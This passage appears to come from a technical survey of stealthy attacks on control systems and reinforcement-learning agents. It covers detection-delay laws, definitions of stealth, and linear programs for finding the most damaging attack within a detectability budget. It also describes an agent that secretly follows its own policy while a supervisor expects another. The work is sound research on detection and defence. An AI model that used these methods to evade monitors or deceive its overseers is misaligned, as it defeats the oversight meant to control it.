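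The weights μ(s) are those of the process under attack, and using the normal weights instead can make a large difference. Suppose the machine has a memory. After a good result, the next one is bad with probability 5% in normal operation and 30% under attack. After a bad result, those probabilities are 50% and 60%. A step yields 0.324 nats of evidence on average if it follows a good result, but only 0.020 if it follows a bad one. In normal operation 91% of results are good, which would give a rate of 0.296 nats per step. Under attack only 57% are good, so more steps follow bad results and the true rate is 0.194. For M = 1,000, the law's estimate of the delay is 36 steps with the correct weights, compared with 23 with the normal ones.

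Unlike Moustakides's theorem, Lai's result describes only how the detection delay grows with M. When observations depend on earlier ones, another test may be faster than CUSUM at a given M, as long as its relative advantage shrinks to zero as M grows.

### What the law assumes

The law rests on five premises, and a real attacker can break several of them on purpose.

The shortest possible delay assumes that the detector knows the attack distribution. Suppose the victim runs CUSUM with the log-likelihood ratios for full substitution, but the attacker substitutes the action on only 20% of steps. The sum then falls on average even during the attack, as it also would with 40% substitution. With 20% substitution, the delay grows roughly as M^0.45 for large M, so multiplying M by ten multiplies the delay by about 2.8. A CUSUM test built for this weaker attack would need only about 78 more steps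 for the same increase in M. A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which fits the attack distribution to the recent data, can restore logarithmic growth in many models.

Uncertainty about normal operation does more lasting harm, because no choice of test can recover the delay it adds. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a lower bound on the delay for a victim who knows only a family of distributions to which normal operation belongs. Their bound replaces the KL divergence in the law with the smallest KL divergence between the attack distribution and any member of that family. If the machine's normal share of bad results could be anything from 10% to 20%, the rate for full substitution falls from 0.511 to 0.223 and the delay more than doubles.

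The attack stays the same over time and does not depend on M. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may be inappropriate when a change lasts only a few steps and detecting it after it ends is too late. With h = 6.9 and a sum that starts at zero, CUSUM on the machine catches a five-step attack before it ends only if all five results are bad, which has a 1 in 32 chance. For an attack this short, the important measure is the probability of an alarm while it lasts, and the mean delay against an endless attack is a poor guide to that probability.

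The law ln M / I assumes that the attack stays fixed as M grows, but an attacker who knows M can choose a weaker attack when M is larger. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that the delay can then grow in proportion to M. The law cannot hold once ln M / I exceeds M, because a victim who ignores the data and raises an alarm with probability 1/M at each step has a mean delay of exactly M.

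The law assumes that the attack produces no move that is impossible in normal operation. Without this assumption, the victim can do better. If the attack jams the machine on 5% of steps and normal operation never does, a victim who waits for a jam detects the attack after 20 steps on average and never has a false alarm. The delay then no longer grows with M. Russo and Proutiere therefore restrict the attacker to moves that could also occur normally. In practice, an "impossible" move is often just one that nobody has seen yet. If jams do occur normally, once in a million steps, a jam adds ln(0.05 / 0.000001) = 10.8 to the sum. Because this is finite, the law applies again, although a single jam is still enough to cross a threshold of 6.9.

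The delay estimate assumes that the attacked process is ergodic. Suppose instead that the plant settles into one of two operating modes and never leaves it. The average log-likelihood ratio under attack then converges to a value that depends on the mode, say 0.5 nats per step in the first and 0.05 in the second. For M = 1,000, the estimated delay is 14 steps in the first mode and 138 in the second, and using the average of the two rates would give the wrong delay for both. An attacker who can see the mode, or steer the plant into the second one, gets the longer delay.

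Finally, M is large. The law is about a ratio, and the ratio can approach 1 very slowly, as the machine's figures show.

| M | Mean delay of CUSUM | ln M / I | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 steps | 4.6 steps | 8.0 steps | 0.57 |
| 560 steps | 8.7 steps | 12.4 steps | 0.70 |
| 7,350 steps | 13.7 steps | 17.4 steps | 0.79 |

The estimate is between three and four steps too long in every row. If that gap persisted, M would have to exceed 10¹⁶ steps before the estimate came within 5% of the delay. The law is much better at predicting differences, such as how much longer the delay becomes when M increases tenfold. An operator who needs the delay itself should calculate or simulate it. For a process with memory, there is no exact optimality theorem to compare the result with.

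## Definitions of a stealthy attack

The law ln M / I suggests defining a stealthy attack as one with a small information rate I. Researchers have also defined stealth in other ways, and an attack can meet one definition but not another.

### A limit on the size of the change

The simplest definition limits how far the attacker may move a signal. For the control channel, Russo and Proutiere allow the attacker to replace a command a only with an action ā for which d(a, ā) ≤ ε, where d is a distance between actions and ε is the limit. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) traces this kind of limit to attacks on image classifiers, where it is a proxy for a change too small to see.

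Two changes of equal size can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Suppose a plant has two inputs, and adding one unit to either raises its own measurement by one unit. The first measurement normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second with a standard deviation of 5. If an attacker adds one unit to the first input, the KL divergence is 50 nats per step, and the victim will detect the change almost at once. If the attacker adds one unit to the second, the divergence is 0.02 nats per step, and a CUSUM test with an M of 1,000 takes about 110 steps on average to detect the change. A large change can also produce no divergence, as when the attacker swaps in the machine's third action, which differs only in fuel use.

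A size limit also doesn't account for how the process moves. If a parked car's position is read ten times a second and an attacker shifts the readings alternately a metre forward and a metre back, every reading is within a metre of the truth, but the car appears to be moving at 20 metres per second. Russo and Proutiere grant that a size limit is useful when the victim can compare the signal with a reference copy, which it usually lacks on the control channel.

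### Passing one particular detector

Many studies of linear systems call an attack stealthy if it gets past a specific test. The controller in these studies typically runs a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement from earlier ones. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the innovation. A chi-squared detector squares each innovation, divides by its normal variance, and raises an alarm if the result is too large.

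ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *When Stealth Requires Memory*, describe an attack that such a detector cannot catch. A sensor sends its innovations to a remote estimator, and the attacker flips the sign of some of them on the way. Their sizes stay the same, so a chi-squared test gives exactly the same output as it would without the attack, and so does a CUSUM test on the squares. The remote estimate still goes wrong, because each flipped innovation pushes it in the wrong direction.

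Whether a different test would catch the attack depends on the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and the attacker chooses which innovations to flip by their size alone, every sequence of innovations remains as probable as before, so no test on the innovations can detect the attack. With other kinds of noise, the sign of a large innovation can be related to the signs of its neighbours. Flipping it then creates a correlation over time that a standard test may detect. Flipping the largest innovations does the most damage, but is also most likely to create this correlation.

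A definition tied to one detector makes sense if the attacker has learned which detector the victim runs, and it often makes the best attack easier to calculate. Zhou and Hu, for example, design attacks against a likelihood-based detector that uses the innovations, and leave GLR tests and sensor watermarking (a secret random signal the defender adds) to future work. But Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta object that results for one class of detectors cannot establish the fundamental limits of detection (*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, 2017).

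### No detector better than guessing

Bai and colleagues let the victim use any detection test. Let p_D be the probability of an alarm under attack and p_F the probability of an alarm in normal operation. A detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm 30% of the time has p_D = p_F = 0.3. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector, at any time, has p_D greater than p_F.

This is the same as requiring the KL divergence of the whole record to be zero at every time. If the two distributions differ, some set of records is more probable under attack, and a detector that raises an alarm on exactly those records does better than guessing.

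Whether an attack counts as stealthy depends on which data the detector receives. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calculates one divergence for an operator who tests all the compromised measurements together and another for an operator who tests them locally. Extra data can never lower the divergence. If an attacker switches the machine to the action that uses more fuel, the attack is strictly stealthy against a victim who sees only the results, but not against one who also has a fuel gauge.

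Whether a strictly stealthy attack can do harm depends on how one measures damage and what the victim observes. In the linear systems that Bai and colleagues study, a strictly stealthy attack on the control channel does no damage, because they measure damage as the error in the predicted measurements. That error shows up in the innovations, which a strictly stealthy attack leaves unchanged. But the extra fuel and the sign flips under Gaussian noise both do harm without showing up in the victim's data.

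A useful definition has to allow degrees of stealth, because strict stealth also rules out attacks that are very hard to detect. If an attacker replaces the machine's action on a random 1% of steps, the share of bad results rises from 10% to 10.4%. The best possible test would need about 23,000 steps to detect the attack 84% of the time with a 16% chance of a false alarm.

### How fast the false-alarm probability can fall

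Bai and colleagues' graded definition imagines a victim who looks at k observations and then decides whether they came from an attack. The victim insists on missing an attack with probability at most δ. As k grows, a good detector can meet that requirement with a smaller and smaller p_F. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for every such detector,

lim sup (k → ∞) of −(1/k) ln p_F ≤ ε,

which means that p_F cannot keep shrinking faster than about e^(−εk).

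The Chernoff–Stein lemma reduces the task of checking every possible detector to calculating one number. Let L be the log-likelihood ratio of the whole k-step record, and suppose that under attack L/k converges to the information rate I. The proof follows from two short inequalities, which Han and Nomura (2017) use as lemmas in *First- and Second-Order Hypothesis Testing for Mixed Memoryless Sources with General Mixture*.

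The victim can achieve the rate I by raising an alarm when L ≥ k(I − η), where η is a small positive number. Under attack L is close to kI, so the probability of a miss goes to zero as k grows. Every record that raises the alarm is at least e^(k(I−η)) times as probable under attack as in normal operation. The probabilities of these records under attack add up to at most 1, so the probability of a false alarm in normal operation is at most e^(−k(I−η)).

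No detector can do better, by the same counting of records that gives the log M law. If a detector misses with probability at most δ, its alarm records have a total probability of at least 1 − δ under attack, nearly all of it from records with L ≤ k(I + η). Each of these records is at least e^(−k(I+η)) times as probable in normal operation as under attack, so p_F is at least roughly (1 − δ)e^(−k(I+η)). Since η can be as small as we like, the best possible rate is I, whatever δ is. The attack is therefore ε-stealthy exactly when I ≤ ε.

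If the victim of full substitution on the machine accepts a 50% chance of missing the attack, the best value of −(1/k) ln p_F falls slowly towards the limiting rate of 0.511. It is 0.70 after 10 steps, 0.62 after 20 and 0.54 after 100.

Both halves of the proof need L/k to settle to the same number on every run, and ergodicity of the attacked data is what guarantees this. Consider again the plant that settles into one of two modes, with rates of 0.5 and 0.05 nats per step, and suppose each mode has probability one half. The average rate is 0.275. Han and Nomura's formula for such mixtures shows that the average is irrelevant:

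- If the victim may miss at most 10% of attacks, the test has to work in both modes, and p_F falls at a rate of only 0.05.
- If the victim may miss 60%, the test can ignore the slow mode, and p_F falls at a rate of 0.5.

Bai and colleagues assume ergodicity to prove that a low average rate makes an attack ε-stealthy. They state the converse without this assumption, but it is needed there too. For example, with δ = 0.1, the two-mode attack is 0.05-stealthy although its average rate is 0.275. Their proof of the converse applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction.

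### A limit on the information rate

Russo and Proutiere derive the same quantity from the theory of detection delay. They call an attack policy φ ε-stealthy if its information rate I is at most ε. For an ergodic process under a fixed attack policy, this definition agrees with that of Bai and colleagues. It is also easier to use, because one can calculate I from the transition probabilities and the two policies without considering any detector.

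Because I is an average over states, an attacker can take large risks in rarely visited states. A divergence of 5 nats in a state visited 1% of the time adds only 0.05 nats to the rate.

A long-run rate also doesn't limit short attacks. If an attacker replaces every action for 20 steps and then stops for good, the long-run rate is zero. But those 20 steps supply 10.2 nats of evidence on average, and a CUSUM test with a threshold of 6.9 will usually raise an alarm before the attack ends. Russo and Proutiere also use a discounted version of the rate, which gives early steps more weight.

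An attack with an infinite rate can still take long to detect. Suppose the machine never jams in normal operation and the attack makes it jam once in a million steps. The rate I is then infinite, but the victim has only a 1% chance of seeing a jam within 10,000 steps. Russo and Proutiere forbid attacks that cause transitions that never occur in normal operation, but this restricts the attacker little when noise makes nearly every transition possible.

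Continuous measurement can also make the divergence infinite. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a victim who watches Brownian noise continuously can tell with certainty whether an attacker has changed the noise's scale. The attacker in the paper therefore changes only the drift. A real sensor takes a finite number of samples, so a change of scale gives only finite evidence.

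### Right at each step, wrong over time

An attacker who forges measurements may get their distribution right at every single step and still leave a trace in their order. Bai and colleagues separate the two kinds of evidence. If the data z₁, z₂, … are independent in normal operation, as Gaussian innovations are, the log-likelihood ratio of each one under attack splits in two:

ln [ p₁(zₙ | past) / p₀(zₙ) ] = ln [ p₁(zₙ | past) / p₁(zₙ) ] + ln [ p₁(zₙ) / p₀(zₙ) ].

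The expected value of the first term on the right is the mutual information between zₙ and the past, which measures how much the earlier values help to predict the next one. The expected value of the other term is the KL divergence between the attacked and normal distributions of zₙ alone. Adding over n gives

KL of the record = Σₙ [ mutual information of zₙ with the past + KL(p₁(zₙ), p₀(zₙ)) ].

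For the machine, suppose an attacker on the observation channel sends invented results. Exactly 10% are bad, as in normal operation, but they come in clusters: a bad result follows a bad one 55% of the time and a good one 5% of the time. The divergence at each step is zero, so a test that treats the results as independent finds no evidence of the attack. The mutual information between neighbouring results is 0.078 nats per step, about 15% of the evidence from full substitution. A victim can use all of this evidence by counting pairs of neighbouring results.

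To avoid both kinds of evidence, an attacker has to make each forged value correctly distributed and independent of the earlier ones. The optimal attack that Bai and colleagues derive for one class of linear systems keeps the innovations independent but increases their variance, so their distribution departs somewhat from the correct one.

### Budgets per step and per trajectory

A limit on the information rate lets evidence accumulate for as long as the attack lasts. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead limit the KL divergence of a whole trajectory, which is everything the victim observes and does in one episode. They call an attack on the observation channel ε-illusory if this divergence is at most ε, and perfectly illusory if it is zero. An attacker cannot meet the limit by assigning each transition a fixed penalty, because how suspicious an observation is depends on the earlier ones.

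Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, define an attack as stealthy if the detector's advantage, p_D − p_F, stays below a number b at all times. They prove that a total KL divergence of at most ln(1/(1 − b²)) is enough to guarantee this. The proof, also given in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022), uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of records. No detector's advantage can exceed this distance, and the KL divergence in turn bounds the distance.

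The table compares a budget of 0.001 nats per step with a budget of 0.01 nats for the whole trajectory. The two budgets are equal over 10 steps. The attacker substitutes the machine's action on a random fraction of steps, as large as the budget allows, and the victim uses the best possible test at the end.

| Steps | Good results lost, per-step budget | Best advantage, per-step budget | Good results lost, trajectory budget | Best advantage, trajectory budget |
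|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 | 0.52 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 1,370 | 1.00 | 13.4 | 0.06 |

Under the per-step budget, the attacker substitutes 3.4% of actions however long the attack lasts. Damage grows in proportion to time, but the total divergence reaches 100 nats by the last row, which makes detection practically certain. Under the trajectory budget, the fraction must shrink as the attack gets longer, reaching 0.03% in the last row, and damage grows only with the square root of time. The attack stays hidden throughout. Khazraei and Pajic's bound limits the detector's advantage to 0.10 for this budget, and Pinsker's inequality, which Patil and colleagues use, lowers the limit to 0.07.

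A per-step budget therefore limits how quickly the victim can detect the attack. It suits an attack on a plant that runs for years, where the attacker expects to be discovered eventually and wants to delay discovery. If the attack is weak enough, the delay can be of the same order as M. A trajectory budget suits an attack with a definite end. It protects the attacker only if the victim judges each episode separately, because the divergences of independent episodes add up. After 100 episodes at 0.01 nats each, the victim has 1 nat of evidence, as in the table's middle row.

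Neither budget limits damage in every process. Khazraei and Pajic consider a plant that is unstable without its controller and an attacker who knows its state and can alter every sensor. The attacker reports the readings of an imaginary plant that started from a slightly different state. The controller then stabilises the imaginary plant instead of the real one, which drifts without limit. The initial difference soon dies away in the reported readings, so the attacker can keep the total divergence as small as they like.

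### The direction of the divergence

Bai and colleagues, Russo and Proutiere, and Khazraei and Pajic all limit KL(attacked, normal). Franzmeyer and colleagues limit KL(normal, attacked), following earlier work on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent data. For full substitution on the machine, KL(attacked, normal) is 0.511 nats per step and KL(normal, attacked) is 0.368, so a limit of 0.4 would permit the attack only under the definition used by Franzmeyer and colleagues.

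By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, if the victim fixes the probability of a miss, the false-alarm probability p_F can fall at the rate KL(attacked, normal). If the victim instead fixes p_F, the probability of a miss can fall at the rate KL(normal, attacked). The log M law for detection delay also uses KL(attacked, normal).

The choice between the two divergences hardly matters for weak attacks. When the attacker replaces 3.4% of the machine's actions, the divergences are 0.00100 and 0.00096. They differ most when the attack adds or removes possible outcomes.

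The attack that causes a jam once in a million steps has an infinite KL(attacked, normal), but its KL(normal, attacked) is only a millionth of a nat per step. An attack whose KL(normal, attacked) is limited to ε over a trajectory can still cause events that are impossible in normal operation, but the probability of seeing one during the trajectory is at most 1 − e^(−ε), or 4.9% for ε = 0.05.

Suppose an attacker on the observation channel reports only good results. KL(attacked, normal) is 0.105 nats per step, since a run of good results is only mildly suspicious. In normal operation, 20 in a row occur 12% of the time. KL(normal, attacked) is infinite, because a single bad result would prove that the attack was not running. An ε-illusory attack can therefore never eliminate an outcome that occurs in normal operation, even if its absence would take a long time to notice.

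The protection a given budget offers the attacker also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If the victim allows a 1% chance of a false alarm and the attacker has a total budget of 0.05 nats, the detection probability p_D is at most 5.5% when the budget applies to KL(attacked, normal), and at most 7.8% when it applies to KL(normal, attacked).

The direction of the KL divergence can change which attack is best. *Gaussian Signalling for Covert Communications* (Yan, Cong and colleagues, 2018) studies a sender who hides a radio signal in noise, where the hidden transmission corresponds to the attack. A Gaussian signal carries the most information under a limit on KL(attacked, normal), but a skewed signal can carry more than a Gaussian one under a limit on KL(normal, attacked).

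## Attacks on the control channel of a Markov decision process

An attacker who accepts a limit ε on the information rate must still decide which commands to replace, in which states, and how often. Russo and Proutiere treat this as a second control problem, in which the attacker is the controller and the victim is part of the process.

### The attacker's own decision process

Because the attacker reads both the state s and the victim's command a, the pair (s, a) is the state of the attacker's decision process, and the delivered action ā is its action. The process then moves to s′, and the victim, following its fixed policy π, issues a new command a′. The next pair is (s′, a′) with probability

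P(s′ | s, ā) π(a′ | s′).

The original command a does not appear here because the process never received it. The attacker still has to keep track of a, because the victim will compare s′ with what a should have produced.

An attacker who only wants to do harm earns −r(s, a) at each step. Because the victim calculates r(s, a) from its own command, the attacker can't change the reward for the current step. The attacker can do damage only by changing the states that follow, so a good attack has to plan ahead.

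Without a limit on detectability, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so at least one optimal attack is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same substitution for the same state and command. An attacker who knows P and π can solve the problem with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. An attacker who knows neither can learn by trial and error. The problem is still an ordinary MDP if the size of each change is limited, because the limit only reduces the set of actions the attacker may deliver.

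### How much the victim can lose

Russo and Proutiere prove that the victim's loss of discounted value, from any starting state, is at most

[2γR* / (1 − γ)²] × max over s, a, ā of TV( P(· | s, a), P(· | s, ā) ),

where R* is the largest possible reward and TV is the total variation distance. A single substitution changes the expected value of the next state by at most 2R*/(1 − γ) times this distance. The remaining factor, γ/(1 − γ), adds up the effects of substitutions at all later steps.

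The bound is very loose. For the machine, the distance is 0.4, so with γ = 0.95 the bound is 304. The actual loss under full substitution is 7.6, and no loss can exceed 20 because the discounted value always lies between 0 and 20. With this γ, the bound is informative only if no substitution changes the next-state probabilities by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Russo and Proutiere emphasise that the bound does not depend on the victim's policy, whereas similar bounds for attacks on observations do. They infer that the loss depends mostly on the process, that a robust policy may not always exist, and that detection may therefore be the better defence.

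A bound this loose is weak evidence for that, since it could omit the policy even if the policy mattered a great deal. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion, but only when the attacker can deliver any action in any state. The victim's commands then have no influence on the process, so the choice of policy affects only how visible the attack is and any rewards that depend on the command itself.

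If the attacker has fewer options, a robust policy can help a lot. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the attacker a list of allowed substitutions for each state and command, and treat the problem as a game in which the victim moves first and the attacker replies. When the victim sees the true state, it can work backwards from the last step, picking the command that leaves it best off after the attacker's best reply. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the process.

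In their example, an agent has 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid without entering lava, and the attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored corners. The policy that is best without an attack earns 3, but an attack on its actions reduces this to −160. The robust policy takes a route between the two corners and still earns 3. This works because the agent knows where the attacker can act and has an equally good route elsewhere. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may not help against too powerful an attacker, and they call for better detection to restrict what the attacker can do.

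### Why the exact problem can be hard

The attacker looks for the policy φ that minimises the victim's value while keeping detectability within the limit I ≤ ε. The attacker must also avoid any transition that could not occur in normal operation.

This problem is awkward to solve directly for φ, because changing φ in one state alters how often the process visits all the others. The usual approach is to solve instead for ξ(s, a, ā), the share of steps on which the state is s, the command is a and the attacker delivers ā. The victim's average reward is a weighted sum of these shares, and the attacker can recover φ from them.

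If the damage is discounted but the information rate is a long-run average, the problem needs two sets of shares. The discounted shares ξ₁ give more weight to early steps, and the long-run shares ξ₀ do not. Both must come from the same attack policy, so for every s, a and ā

ξ₀(s, a, ā) ξ₁(s, a) = ξ₁(s, a, ā) ξ₀(s, a),

where ξ(s, a) is the sum of ξ(s, a, ā) over ā. Because this equation multiplies unknowns together, a point halfway between two solutions usually fails to satisfy it. The set of permitted solutions is therefore not convex, and a method that improves the attack in small steps can get stuck at one that is only locally best.

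When the damage is an average per step, the exact problem is convex, although Russo and Proutiere also describe this case as hard because the KL divergence depends on φ. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) prove the key fact for a closely related problem in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*. Their agent secretly follows its own policy while a supervisor, who sees only the states, expects it to follow another. They show that the KL divergence between the two is a convex function of the expected time spent in each state-action pair.

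The same reasoning applies to the control channel. If we average the shares of two attacks, the information rate of the resulting attack is at most the average of their rates, so the attacks with I ≤ ε form a convex set. The average damage is linear in the shares, so a standard convex solver can find the most damaging attack in this set. The same is true if the attacker discounts damage and information at the same rate.

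### An upper bound on the information rate

Russo and Proutiere replace I with a quantity that is easier to handle. The exact rate first mixes the next-state distributions of the substituted actions and then takes the KL divergence of the mixture. Their version takes the divergence for each substituted action and then averages:

Ī = Σ μ(s) π(a | s) φ(ā | s, a) KL( P(· | s, ā), P(· | s, a) ),

where the sum runs over s, a and ā.

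To show that I ≤ Ī, they use the log-sum inequality. For positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ, it states that

(Σ uᵢ) ln( Σ uᵢ / Σ vᵢ ) ≤ Σ uᵢ ln( uᵢ / vᵢ ).

Fix s, a and s′, and let each i be one possible substitution ā. Set u = φ(ā | s, a) P(s′ | s, ā) and v = φ(ā | s, a) P(s′ | s, a). Summed over ā, u gives P^φ(s′ | s, a) and v gives P(s′ | s, a), so the left side of the inequality is the term for s′ in the exact divergence. On the right side, φ cancels inside the logarithm. Summing over s′ and averaging over states and commands gives the bound.

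The bound treats a randomly timed attack as if the victim knew when each substitution took place. In the machine example, suppose the attacker substitutes the action on every fourth step. A victim who has worked out the schedule can ignore the other three steps and gain 0.511 nats from the fourth, an average of 0.128 nats per step. If the attacker instead substitutes on a random quarter of steps, the damage is the same, but the victim cannot tell which steps to examine. It sees only that 20% of results are bad instead of 10%, which gives 0.044 nats per step. Both attacks still have Ī = 0.128, the value for a victim who knows the timing.

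The next table estimates the delay as ln M divided by the rate, with M = 10,000. It assumes the victim runs a CUSUM test built for the attack in question.

| Steps substituted at random | I | Upper bound Ī | Delay from I | Good results lost before the alarm | Same loss, estimated from Ī |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.511 | 0.511 | 18 steps | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 0.154 | 0.255 | 60 steps | 12.0 | 7.2 |
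| 25% | 0.044 | 0.128 | 207 steps | 20.7 | 7.2 |

Substituting less often does more damage in total, because halving the share of substituted steps halves the damage per step but cuts the information rate by a factor of more than three. The upper bound Ī does not reflect this advantage. On the machine, Ī falls in proportion to the damage, so an attacker who planned with it would see no benefit in substituting less often.

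The detection times estimated in the table are too long, especially for weak attacks. The formulas for Brownian noise that Ramtin and colleagues use give about 15 steps for full substitution and 115 for a quarter, with losses of 5.9 and 11.5 good results. The weaker attack still does more damage, but about twice as much rather than three times as much.

An attacker who uses the upper bound Ī will stay within a fixed budget but do less damage than they could. A budget of 0.044 nats per step allows random substitution on 25% of steps under the exact rate but only 8.7% under Ī, which does about a third of the damage. A defender who calculates the worst attack from Ī will therefore underestimate how much harm an undetected attacker can do.

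### The linear program and its randomised solution

If both the damage and the information rate are discounted, their constraints can use the same set of shares. Russo and Proutiere weight the divergence t steps after the attack begins by (1 − γ)γᵗ. These weights add up to 1, so the result is still a rate per step, and it approaches the long-run rate as γ approaches 1. The gap between the discounted and long-run rates is larger if the starting state affects the process for a long time.

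The machine with memory had a long-run rate of 0.194 under attack. With γ = 0.95, its discounted rate is 0.203 if the attack begins after a good result and 0.182 if it begins after a bad one.

With both changes, the attacker's problem becomes a linear program. The attacker minimises the victim's reward

Σ ξ(s, a, ā) r(s, a),

where every share is at least zero and three conditions hold:

- For each s and a, Σ_ā ξ(s, a, ā) = π(a | s) [ (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, ā′) ξ(s′, a′, ā′) ], where p₀ is the distribution of the starting state and the second sum runs over s′, a′ and ā′.
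- The sum of ξ(s, a, ā) KL( P(· | s, ā), P(· | s, a) ) over all s, a and ā is at most ε.
- ξ(s, a, ā) = 0 for any substitution that could cause a transition impossible under a.

The first condition makes the shares consistent with how the process evolves. The process can be in state s only if it started there or moved there, and the victim then issues command a with probability π(a | s). Once a solver has found the shares, the attack policy is φ(ā | s, a) = ξ(s, a, ā) / Σ_ā ξ(s, a, ā).

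The optimal attack is usually randomised, because deterministic attacks seldom use exactly the permitted amount of information. On the machine, an attacker who bases each decision on the last result has only four deterministic options:

| When the attacker substitutes | Good results lost per step | Information rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Only after a bad result | 0.067 | 0.085 |
| Only after a good result | 0.257 | 0.328 |
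| Always | 0.4 | 0.511 |

With a budget of 0.044, a deterministic attacker can do nothing, but a randomised attacker can use the whole budget, for example by substituting after 64% of bad results and never after a good one. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region. Without the information limit, the corners are deterministic policies. The limit excludes some of these policies and creates new corners on the edges between policies that differ for a single state and command, so the attacker never needs to randomise for more than one combination of state and command.

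Randomising also hides which steps the attacker has altered, and only the exact rate accounts for this. Substituting after 64% of bad results has an exact rate of 0.032. Substituting on a random 8.7% of all steps does the same damage at a rate of 0.006, making it about five times harder to detect. The two attacks are equally good under the linear program, so an attacker has to use the exact rate to see that the second is better.

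Karabag and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent must reach a particular state with probability 20%, but the supervisor's policy reaches it 10% of the time. Always taking the action that leads straight there gives a divergence of 2.30 nats. The best policy takes that action only 11% of the time, just enough to meet the target, and has a divergence of 0.04 nats.

An attacker who doesn't know the process can try to learn the attack. Russo and Proutiere recommend methods for constrained problems, with a policy that can randomise. It is simpler to subtract a penalty β from the attacker's reward for each nat of information. But with Ī in the penalty, this is an ordinary MDP again, so it has a deterministic solution. On the machine, the attacker does best with full substitution for any β below 0.78 and with no attack for any β above it, so no value of β leads to a moderate attack.

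### The inventory experiment

Russo and Proutiere test their attacks on a simulated warehouse that holds up to 35 items. In each round the victim decides how many items to order, knowing only that demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6. An order costs 3 plus 2 per item, keeping an item in stock costs 2, and each sale brings in 4. The victim follows the best policy for γ = 0.95, and the attacker changes the size of the victim's orders.

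The ban on impossible transitions severely limits the attacker here. If the attacker orders more than the victim asked for and demand happens to be zero, the stock ends up higher than the victim's order could have made it, which proves an attack. That happens about once in 400 rounds. Unless the warehouse is already full, the attacker can therefore only order less than the victim asked for. If the stock never runs out, an order one item short gives the victim 0.09 nats of evidence, and an order three items short gives 0.69.

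The experiment compares three attacks with settings chosen so that the victim loses about the same amount of reward:

- The size-limited attack may change an order by up to 3 items and has no limit on its information rate.
- The randomised attack solves the linear program with ε = 0.21.
- The deterministic attack uses a penalty of β = 6.2.

Each attack began after 25 rounds, when the stock had settled into its normal pattern, and the results are averages over 100 simulations. The victim ran a CUSUM test, which was given the transition probabilities under attack, and a GLR test, which estimated them using 38 overlapping windows covering the last 5 to 190 rounds.

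The curves of the two test statistics show that the randomised attack was the hardest of the three to detect. It took roughly three times as long to detect as the size-limited attack, although both did similar damage. A similar ratio should hold at any high threshold, because the delay is roughly h / I.

The penalised attack behaved as it does on the machine. Its information rate was 0.56 for β below about 12 and zero above that. Below that threshold, lowering β increased the damage without changing the long-run rate. Russo and Proutiere explain that the attack reduced its detectability only in the early rounds, which the discounted rate gives more weight to.

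This is good evidence that a limit on size is a poor way to stay hidden, at least in this warehouse. It is weaker evidence of how well a stealthy attacker could do. The linear program limits Ī, so an attack based on the exact rate could have been even harder to detect. But the discounted version of Ī never exceeded the long-run version in these simulations, so an attacker who keeps the discounted version within the budget may still exceed the budget in the long run.

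### If the victim also sees the rewards

Suppose the victim receives a reward reading that depends on the action actually carried out, instead of calculating its rewards. Let q(r | s, a) be the distribution of that reading without an attack, and q^φ its distribution under attack. Russo and Proutiere then add a second term, ln(q^φ / q), to the log-likelihood ratio and a second KL divergence to the information rate. The upper bound and the linear program each gain a corresponding term and otherwise stay the same.

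The extra term can expose attacks that cannot be detected from the states, such as a switch to the machine's third action, which uses two units of fuel instead of one. If the fuel gauge's random errors have a standard deviation of 2 units, each reading gives 0.125 nats of evidence, and with M = 10,000 the estimated delay is 74 steps. If the gauge is exact, the first reading reveals the switch, so the attacker's problem is only interesting when the readings are noisy.

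Adding the two divergences gives the correct rate for a deterministic attack but too low a rate for a randomised one. A substituted action affects both the reading and the next state, so unusual values of the two tend to occur together. Suppose the fuel gauge reads high 10% of the time in normal operation and 50% of the time after a substituted action. If the attacker substitutes on a random quarter of steps, the results and the readings each provide 0.044 nats, or 0.089 in total. A victim who examines them jointly gets 0.105 nats, which is still below the upper bound of 0.255.

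### Choosing a policy that exposes attacks

The linear program can also be used to minimise the information rate for a given level of damage. For a chosen level ρ, Russo and Proutiere look for the attack with the smallest rate Ī among those that reduce the victim's average reward to ρ or less. This minimum rate measures how detectable these attacks are under the victim's policy, so an operator can use it to compare policies.

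Suppose the machine also has a slow setting that gives good results 99% of the time, but each good result is worth only 0.9, so the average reward is 0.891 instead of 0.9. To lower the average to 0.8 on the normal setting, an attacker has to raise the share of bad results from 10% to 20%, which gives a rate of 0.044 nats per step. On the slow setting, the attacker has to raise it from 1% to 11%, which gives 0.172 nats per step. With M = 10,000, the slow setting reduces the estimated detection delay from 207 steps to 54, while lowering the victim's normal reward by 1%.

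These figures use the exact rate. For the normal setting, the linear program would give 0.128 instead of 0.044, because the smallest Ī is never lower than the smallest I. A rating based on Ī can therefore make a policy look better at exposing attacks than it is. The convex version avoids this but takes longer to compute.

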